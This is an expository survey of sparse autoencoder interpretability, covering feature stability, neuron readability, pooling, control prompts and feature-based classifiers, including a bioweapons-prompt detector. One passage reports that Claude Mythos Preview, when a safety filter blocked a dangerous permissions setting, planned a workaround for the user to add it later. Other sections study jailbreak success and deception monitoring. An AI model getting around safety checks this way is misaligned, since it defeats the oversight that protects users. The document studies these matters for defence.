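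One test of completeness was to add single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. If it rose, the new feature mostly duplicated existing ones, so the reconstruction counted the same information twice. A dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Each further doubling, up to 12,288 features, also added new information.

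"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features can be broken into smaller ones by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given labels for the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdown was far from complete, since the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

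Sparsity can favor features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. Six features, one for each color and each shape, can describe every colored shape with two active at a time. If there are instead nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active. A larger dictionary has room for all nine. Leask and colleagues therefore doubt that training ever larger SAEs will produce a canonical list of features, and they advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

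### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries converge on something real. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed list, and that the atoms' directions are far enough apart to identify which atoms are in the sum. Under these assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries recover progressively more.

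Their example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until they need to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better when the scenes vary.

More precisely, let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom *i*, and number the M atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary with *m* features, define the tail as

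T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the *m* most common. The theorem guarantees recovery of every atom whose frequency pᵢ is at least C × T(m), where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. This holds only if any two atoms sometimes occur apart and L0 is set correctly. The guarantee is weak. For example, if an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, making the dictionary 100 times as large guarantees recovery of only about 10 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

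The proofs are computer-checked, so the question is whether real models satisfy the assumptions. The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many features in a small dictionary also appear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different text share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries contain both broad features and the narrower ones under them, so a broad feature lost to splitting should eventually return.

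Peng and colleagues tested these with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search, and does not generate text.

In the test of the first prediction, about 73% of the directions in the Gemini model's 4,096-feature dictionaries and 69% in the Nemotron model's had a match in all five larger sizes. The test of the second prediction compared dictionaries trained on five collections of text, and each pair shared 26–59% of directions. The principal components of the same data, which do not depend on sparsity, usually matched in about 1% of cases and never in more than 15%, so similar data alone does not explain the overlap.

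For the third, they used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features were best at recovering every level. The table shows how often the Gemini model's best feature for "starts with a" fired on three groups of words.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
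| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each replaced the general feature in some cases. At the largest size, the general feature returned. But L0 had also risen from 32 to 128, and the dip disappeared when the researchers raised L0 to 128 in the smaller dictionaries too. Too low an L0 may therefore cause much of the splitting, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work would suggest. It might also explain Leask and colleagues' Einstein feature, which came from a dictionary with an L0 of about 42. Chanin and colleagues, however, concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough to remove absorption.

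The results conflict less with the seed test than they first appear to, partly because the share of reproducible features can fall while their number grows. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the reproducible share was 42% of 32,768 features (about 13,800) and 30% of 131,072 (about 39,300), although the two figures come from different models. Peng and colleagues also used a looser test, which compares only decoder directions.

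The theory still needs testing on the residual streams of models that generate text, where most SAEs are used. Even there, recovering an atom would show only that the model's activations contain it. Showing that later layers use it would require an intervention.

### The case for reading neurons instead

Goodfire researchers have proposed skipping the second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition and that the model's own neurons are already understandable. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. He now thinks this interpretation was a mistake, because no later neuron reads the combination of neurons that supposedly held the car information.

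His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After he changed the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

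Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves. About 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 OpenAI project that he started, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as a neuron expanding to a related pattern, but someone else could reasonably call it polysemantic. He also warns that the percentages are only a rough guide and change with how weak activations are treated.

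In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge using these descriptions distinguished passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

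Random text is an easy comparison, as it is for SAE labels, so the 95% doesn't show that the descriptions are precise. The simulation result is better evidence, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline, which is important because a capable model can find a pattern in many things.

Research from outside Goodfire also supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons described a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features did.

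Neurons have a clear advantage here because they are part of the model and do not depend on an SAE's seed. But readable neurons would not rule out superposition. A model usually has many more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions that the neurons write there cannot all be at right angles, even if each neuron has one clear function. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, also argues. Most public SAEs are trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own to read.

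The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 on OpenAI's interest in Cammarata's work, but there seems to be no detailed published rebuttal yet. A useful next test would score neurons and SAE features from the same model on the same passages, including near misses.

### Working with a list that is not unique

Instability affects a typical reading less than you would expect from the headline figures. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, 64 features are active on an average token. Multiplying the number of features in each group by how often they fire gives about 38 stable features and 3 unstable ones, and the rest reappear in some runs but not others. Two people using different seeds would therefore get different lists that share many features, and both lists could be useful descriptions of the same activation.

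A classifier built on one SAE also avoids this problem as long as nobody replaces the SAE. The SAE's features keep firing by the same rules, so users can measure the classifier's error rate on new examples in the usual way. Retraining the SAE means redoing the feature numbers, labels and cutoffs.

Some claims need evidence from more than one dictionary. The number of deception features an investigator finds in a model depends on the SAE's size, L0 and seed. Finding none doesn't show that the model has none, because another training run might produce one, or a more specific feature might have absorbed the concept. Before claiming either a count or an absence, an investigator should search several dictionaries and train a probe on the raw activations.

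If a finding depends on one feature, the investigator should train a second SAE with a new seed and check whether a similar feature fires on the same passages. If none does, a group of features in the second SAE may together cover the same direction. If so, the investigator can restate the finding as a claim about that group and test it by ablating all of the group's features at once.

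## Reading one internal state feature by feature

A single token usually activates dozens or hundreds of features, many of which reflect grammar, punctuation or position in the text. To find the few worth reporting, an investigator chooses which tokens to read, runs the encoder on them, drops features that fire almost everywhere and ranks the rest. The investigator then compares the results with those from a matched control prompt and checks the feature labels against raw examples.

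### Last token or whole prompt

A language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation is computed from the whole prompt. *Follow the Features* (2026), which describes a way to choose training examples for language models by their SAE features, gives this as the reason for reading only the last token. But the last activation may not retain everything in the prompt, so a concept from the middle of a long prompt may have no active feature at the end.

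The alternative is to encode every token and combine each feature's values into one number, which is called pooling. Suppose that on a four-token prompt, feature A has the values 0, 8, 0 and 0, and feature B has the values 1, 1, 1 and 3.

| Rule | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over tokens | 2 | 1.5 |
| Maximum over tokens | 8 | 3 |
| Keep the strongest feature on each token, then add up | 8 | 5 |

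Using only the last token misses A entirely, and taking the mean dilutes it. Taking the maximum preserves A but discards how often each feature fired. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) uses a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The last rule in the table is a version of that rule, and its totals grow with the length of the prompt.

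The maximum also depends on prompt length, because a longer prompt gives a feature more chances to fire by mistake. If a feature fires wrongly on one token in 1,000, it has a 0.1% chance of firing wrongly on the last token. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%, assuming that mistakes are independent.

A cutoff can compensate for differences in transcript length. In its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took the maximum value of selected features over whole transcripts from the model's training and flagged a transcript if the maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This corrects for length only if the calibration transcripts are about as long as the ones under study.

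No rule is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares the rules on three tasks that involve detecting environmental, social and governance topics. Using the last token worked best for the first task, and using the maximum worked best for the other two, possibly because only a few tokens in those texts carried a strong signal. In *Follow the Features*, the last token did slightly better than the mean.

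Pooling can also make features look better than they are. Taking the maximum over tokens suits a feature, because zero means it is inactive and a high value means it fired strongly. It suits a single coordinate of the residual stream much less, because the coordinate has no particular meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests this on 60 datasets and finds that classifiers using each feature's maximum beat last-token probes on raw activations 19.6% of the time. The feature classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7% when the researchers let both sides choose between last-token and pooled versions, and gave the raw-activation probe a better form of pooling that learns how much to weight each token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling alone does not explain why studies of feature classifiers disagree, since the studies also differ in their choice of features, classifiers and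 baselines.

Which tokens matter can depend on the layer. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, searched for small changes to activations that would make a chat model refuse a harmful request it had answered. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the changes were on the tokens of the request. In the middle layers, more were on the formatting tokens that follow every request, and nearly all were on punctuation or formatting. An investigator who looks only at the tokens for the words of a request could therefore miss much of what drives the answer.

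*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes training an SAE on the average activation of a whole stretch of text, instead of pooling features. This gives one short list of features per passage but doesn't show which token was responsible. With an ordinary SAE, it is safer to encode each token before pooling, because the SAE was not trained on averaged activations.

### Features that fire almost everywhere

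Some features fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. They appear on nearly every list and are hard to label, so a common first step is to drop them. One can also drop features that fire mainly on the start-of-sequence token, a marker before the first word. Templeton and colleagues found several of these near the top of their rankings.

Dropping frequent features loses information. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its frequent features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer frequent features. Removing the directions of as many rarer features did not have this effect, so the frequent ones reflect something in the activations rather than just an accident of training.

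Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes a single line in activation space. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others raise or lower the probability of words that start with a certain letter. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token.

The most awkward pairs seem to change meaning with the text. In one passage, one feature of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two fired on healthcare and on a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered with features from such pairs, the model's continuation often moved toward the topic the feature had fired on in that passage.

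They had another model judge which of the two features each continuation matched. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge rated 2–5% of continuations unclear when given examples from the same passage, but 53–80% when given examples from other passages. The standard labelling procedure draws its examples from many texts, so it is likely to give these features vague or wrong labels. Anyone who wants to know which of two subjects the model is currently tracking should check where these features fire in the current prompt before discarding them.

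### Ranking by activation or by effect

Sorting the remaining features by value gives a rough picture of what the text contains, but it may reveal little about why the model gives a particular answer. Templeton and colleagues tested this on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, the capital of California. Features for the Lakers, California and Los Angeles were active, but they ranked 70th, 97th and 162nd by value across the prompt. When the team ablated each active feature in turn, all three were among the five with the largest effect on the answer.

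Ablating every feature takes one run of the model per feature and token, so Templeton and colleagues also used the kind of gradient estimate that Guo and colleagues later tested. They first chose two possible answers, here "Sacramento" and "Albany", and took the difference between the model's scores for them. Call the gradient of this difference at one token g. The estimated contribution of feature *i* at that token is

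fᵢ(x) × (g · dᵢ)

A feature with value 10 whose direction has a dot product of 0.01 with the gradient contributes 0.1. A feature with value 2 and a dot product of 0.4 contributes 0.8, eight times as much despite its lower value. On the Bryant prompt, eight of the top ten features by this estimate were also in the top ten by ablation, compared with only three of the top ten by value.

As a check, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The features for California and Los Angeles had little effect, while features for rivalry and competition ranked near the top. This suggests that the ranking depends on the question and not just on the subject.

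To rank features by effect, the investigator must name an output in advance, and the choice of the second answer can change the list. With other second answers, the team found features for trivia questions or place names in general. On some prompts, the ranking showed only features tied to the input or the output. The team called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. Sorting by activation is the better way to start when the investigator does not yet know which output to ask about.

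### Control prompts and raw examples

A control prompt should have the same format as the prompt being studied and differ only in the concept of interest. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and removed every feature that was also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. The strongest remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions and ghosts. Without the control, features for questions and chat formatting might have taken up much of the list.

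It is better to compare a feature's values on the two prompts than to remove every feature that is active on the control. A feature with value 1 on the control and 20 on the prompt under study may be the one the investigator wants. A single pair of prompts also differs in accidental ways, so Templeton and colleagues often used several prompts on the same concept and kept only the features active on all of them.

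Kumar and Ahuja combined a control with a ranking by effect. They compared a plainly worded request that the model refused, which was the control, with a reworded version that it answered. In the reworded version, they changed one feature direction on one token to its value in the refused version, then recomputed the gradient to choose the next change. In Llama, the first token of the answer matched the original refusal after about six changes on average. Earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes, partly because they averaged over tokens and chose all the changes at once.

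Even with a reading this short, Kumar and Ahuja found the early-layer results for Llama slow to interpret and easy to get wrong. In one case, the change that finally produced a refusal strengthened a feature that seemed to stand for harmless questions, so they suspected they had misread the feature. They still found Llama much easier to interpret than Gemma 2, and attributed this to the chats in the training text of Llama's SAE.

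The last step is to read the passages behind each label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the best feature for a task about places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who relied on the label would have discarded that feature. The passages should include some that activate the feature weakly as well as some that activate it strongly, and the investigator should check which tokens made the feature fire in the current prompt.

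### Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried to use features to detect prompts that seek harmful information about biological weapons. They trained linear classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and on prompts written by people. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data.

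The easiest classifier to interpret was a small decision tree, which sorts prompts by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question was whether a certain feature exceeded a threshold close to zero, which in practice means whether it fired at all. A simplified two-level tree used one feature that responded to mentions of a dangerous pathogen and two that each responded to questions about a different kind of handling. The tree shows the grounds for its verdict, while an ordinary classifier would give only a score. A reviewer can therefore see whether a prompt only mentions a pathogen, as a news report about an outbreak would, or also asks about handling it.

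Decision trees were clearer but less accurate than linear classifiers, even with five levels, the depth that did best on the validation data. Trees built on features were more accurate than trees built on raw activations, as one would expect if single features are more meaningful than single coordinates.

The features also revealed a flaw in the training data. One feature with a strong weight toward "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, which should have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous. In three of the synthetic sets, it fired on 10–15% of the prompts, and most of its activity was on harmless ones. The classifier had therefore learned a pattern that held in the data but was useless as a general rule. Such a pattern could cause errors in both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier.

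When the team removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but did not change on the human-written prompts. The classifier's high score on data from the same source as the training set was therefore partly due to its mistaken reliance on the cue. SAE features made the cue easy to notice, although researchers can also find such cues without an SAE.

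On the synthetic prompts, feature classifiers matched or slightly beat raw-activation classifiers, but only when they used each feature's maximum over the prompt. On the human-written prompts, the last token worked better than the maximum, and raw activations slightly beat features for Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which makes it easier to fit quirks of the synthetic training data. The weaker result on human-written prompts matters more for practical use because real users write their own prompts.

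The best result for features came from a test set that the team had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted into encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. In one example, filling a harmless question about pneumonia with abbreviations and misspellings changed the raw-activation classifier's classification but not the feature classifier's.

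If a language model has learned to expect markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, the training text for both the SAE and the classifier should include them. Adding the markers to the classifier's data improved the feature classifier, and training the SAE on extra biology text improved the classifier further on every set except the human-written one.

The team asked readers to treat this work as preliminary, like a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting. They also called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most. The study covers only one subject, so the figure of 0.96 does not show that features generalize better in other areas.

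### Representing a topic and doing the thing

When a feature for lying is active, the model may be lying, answering a question about lying, or writing a story in which someone lies. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". They are similarly cautious about the features that fired when they asked Claude about itself. A feature for emotions, for example, might fire because the model is about to deny having emotions.

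Anthropic faced this problem on a large scale when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged transcripts by their maximum feature values, then used another Claude model to sort them into groups. It discarded groups in which the feature had fired only because Mythos Preview was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

A feature can reflect the model's own action without showing how the model regards that action. In one case, a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. But a separate model, which sometimes embellishes, wrote text explanations of the same activations that described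 the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. But the solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature could separate the two kinds of text perfectly by detecting those words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features found this way detect reasoning or only the wording that accompanies it.

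For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features whose maximum values differed most between reasoning and other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into non-reasoning text, and 45% to 90% of the features fired, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote new non-reasoning text that made it fire and reworded real reasoning to stop it firing, so no feature passed all the tests.

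They also give a theoretical reason why SAEs might be biased toward such cues. Suppose a reasoning activation has a component of size 1 for a recurring word. The reasoning varies from case to case, and its component, also of size 1, is spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers every value by 0.25 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The word keeps a value of 0.75, while almost all the small values disappear. By their theorem, at most 1.4% of the squared size of the reasoning component survives on average. This simplified model assumes a perfect dictionary, so it shows how the bias could arise but doesn't measure its size in a real SAE.

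The criteria were strict, and a group of features might track reasoning even if no single feature does. But the test is easy to adapt. To check whether a feature tracks lying, an investigator can write an honest text about lies and a false statement that the model can identify as false but that doesn't mention lying. If the feature fires only on the honest text, it tracks the topic of lying rather than lying itself.

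### Weak and missing features

A feature's label usually fits its strong activations best. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label fit about 1,000 activations for each of several features. The strongest activations nearly always fit, and weak ones fit less often. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for certain parts.

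A weak activation could mean that the model is unsure whether a concept is present, that the text contains something related, or that the SAE has separated two concepts badly. The list of features does not show which of these is true. Comparing each value with the feature's usual range helps show whether the activation is weak, since a value of 3 is strong for a feature that peaks at 5 and weak for one that peaks at 100. Templeton and colleagues found that setting small values to zero can make features more specific with little harm to the reconstruction.

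A missing feature is even harder to interpret. The dictionary may have no feature for the concept, as with some London boroughs, or the feature may exist but not fire. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature for the phrase "living room" that had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase. Someone using this feature to check a French prompt would wrongly conclude that the prompt did not mention a living room.

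The bioweapons study gives a more direct sign of how much a list of features can omit. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the reconstruction error, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on features or raw activations. One possible reason is that shrinkage leaves a trace of every active feature in the error, but the team did not test this. In one case for Claude 3 Sonnet, features alone had done worse than raw activations, and adding the error classifier's output to the features closed the gap.

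## Classifying with features compared with raw activations

An SAE's encoder computes every feature value from the activation, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the few active features don't fully reconstruct the activation. With unlimited labelled examples, a flexible enough classifier would do at least as well on raw activations as on features, whatever the task. If features do better in practice, it must be because they make a good rule easier to find from the examples available.

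### When features could help

Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 20 labelled prompts can almost always find weights that fit every label, even if the labels are random. Most such weights will fail on new prompts. If one sparse autoencoder feature tracks the concept, a classifier limited to a few features has fewer ways to go wrong. This limit is a form of inductive bias. It could also help when some labels are wrong, because a classifier that uses few features is less able to fit the mistakes. It could help when the test data differ from the training data too, provided the chosen features track the concept and not some quirk of the training set.

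Choosing features from a large dictionary can overfit a small training set. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features that each fire on a random half of all prompts. With 10 labelled prompts, about 16 features will match all 10 labels by chance, or about 1,000 if the dictionary has a million features. Real features behave less randomly, but some can still match a small set of labels by chance.

A linear classifier on features can also draw boundaries that a linear classifier on activations cannot. Suppose a model represents three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and three prompts with one concept each have the activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The third activation is halfway between the other two, so any weighted sum gives it a score halfway between theirs, and no linear probe on activations can put it above a cutoff and both of the others below. A TopK SAE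 with these three directions that keeps only the feature with the largest dot product on each token activates the third feature only on the third prompt, so a linear probe on its features can separate that prompt from the others.

A single ReLU or JumpReLU feature doesn't have this advantage. It fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, which is the same kind of rule a linear probe uses. On one token, it therefore can't beat the best possible linear probe, though it can beat a probe trained on limited data.

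Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that cases like the three-concept example may be common. They estimate that if a model represents a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. These estimates ignore unknown constant factors, so only the size of the gap is informative.

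One test of the idea used artificial data, with combinations of concepts at test time that never occurred in training. Classification accuracy was about 97% when a slow algorithm used the true dictionary to solve for the active concepts separately on each input. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Running the slow algorithm with the SAE's dictionary barely helped, so the main problem was that the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

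Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the two kinds of probe on eight text-classification tasks. With Pythia-70M, both averaged 92.21% accuracy. With Gemma-2-2B, feature probes averaged 94.63% and raw-activation probes 95.62%. The slow algorithm with its own dictionary reached 95.79%, so better dictionaries might eventually give features a small lead. The test texts were the same kind as the training texts, so the results don't show what happens with new combinations of concepts.

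Experiments on artificial data also show that a linear probe can detect features more accurately than an SAE when labels are plentiful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on about two million labelled activations from their synthetic benchmark to detect its 4,096 most common true features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best type of SAE, which learned its features without labels.

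### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions in which the inductive bias of features helps with classification. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

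All the main tests used the activation at the last token. For each feature, the researchers computed the gap between its average value on positive and negative training examples:

sᵢ = |average of fᵢ on positives − average of fᵢ on negatives|

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest gaps and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that this ranking ignores differences in scale between features. A feature that averages 60 on positives and 50 on negatives ranks above one that is always 5 on positives and 0 on negatives, even though the second separates the classes perfectly. Correcting for scale helps mainly when the classifier uses fewer than 32 features.

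The baselines were five classifiers on raw activations: logistic regression, regression on the principal components, a nearest-neighbor method, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network.

The researchers then asked how much a practitioner would gain from having feature probes as an extra option. The practitioner trains the five raw-activation classifiers, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and records its AUC on separate test data. The practitioner then repeats the process with feature probes among the candidates, and the change in test AUC measures the gain. This is fairer than training probes on dozens of SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data, since one of them is bound to score well by chance.

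With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a practitioner would have chosen a feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC would have fallen slightly. Results were similar in the harder conditions, where the bias should have mattered more.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for feature probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
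| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with changes such as translation or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows directly compare one feature probe with logistic regression, because the researchers couldn't use validation data with wrong labels, or from before the shift, to pick a probe. The results for the smallest training sets are also less informative than they look, because several methods often had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favor of the feature probe.

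Feature probes also lost when the researchers compared the best of them directly with the best raw-activation method. The result is therefore not fully explained by the chance that a practitioner with more options will pick a probe that only looks good on validation data. A better objection is that the researchers used layer 20 throughout because the raw-activation classifiers did best there, and some concepts may have cleaner features at other layers.

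To find out why feature probes handled shifted data badly, the researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to rank the top eight features for three tasks by relevance, based on their labels. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and didn't help on the third. These gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem. The relevant features often failed too, like the "living room" feature that did not fire in French. Labels were also a poor guide to which features would work on shifted data. In the living-room task, the feature that o1 ranked last, with a label about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on the French text.

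Classification performance rose slightly across eight types of SAE released over about 15 months, but the trend was well within the noise. The researchers present the study as one careful data point rather than a verdict on SAEs. They note that even a perfect dictionary might have only a mild advantage at this kind of classification.

### Ordinary probes also expose false cues

A list of features should at least make it easier to see when a classifier relies on the wrong thing. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a period, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Features also showed that a classifier could use the length of news articles in one collection to identify their topics, with an AUC of about 0.99.

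The researchers then tried to find the punctuation cue without an SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and listed the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation. This method works for any linear probe and takes little effort.

Something similar happened with CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset wrongly marks as grammatical. An ordinary probe also found mislabeled sentences. The combined vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% of labels in an earlier check, so the true error rate may be lower than 25%.

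On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature agreed with the language models more often than a probe with 128 features, which did much better than logistic regression. Ideally, features would resist bad labels in this way. But all three had about the same accuracy across all the sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

Features still have two practical advantages over a probe trained on raw activations. Neuronpedia already stores labels and example passages for many features, which saves an investigator time. Features also separate cues that a probe merges into one score. The tokens with the highest probe scores may not reveal a false cue if it is only the probe's third most important input.

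### Single features as concept detectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a single feature detects the concept in its label. It covered two layers in each of two chat-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and every method that needed training got 144 examples. The test set included near misses that used a related word in a different sense.

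| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best single feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest probes. It subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, then scores a new activation by its dot product with the resulting vector.

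The gap between 0.695 and 0.917 matters most to someone who reads features. Both scores come from the same dictionaries. The only difference is that the higher score came from choosing each feature by its behavior on examples instead of by its label, so many of the labels must have pointed to the wrong feature for the task. Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. This is a strong reason to test a labelled feature on a few dozen examples before using it as a detector.

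The test was fairly easy. A classifier that used only word counts, without running the model, scored within 0.003 of the best single feature, so the synthetic texts must have contained obvious verbal cues. The ranking of the methods changed little when the researchers added negative examples until only about 1% of the data was positive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's separate finding that simple methods beat SAEs at steering, but that dispute doesn't affect the detection scores. Those scores don't measure how well classifiers that combine many features perform.

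### Detecting personal information at Rakuten

Feature probes did better in a system now used by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system, a filter for personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The filter has to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese. To protect customers, the team could not train it on real messages, so they used examples written by a language model. The filter still had to work on real messages.

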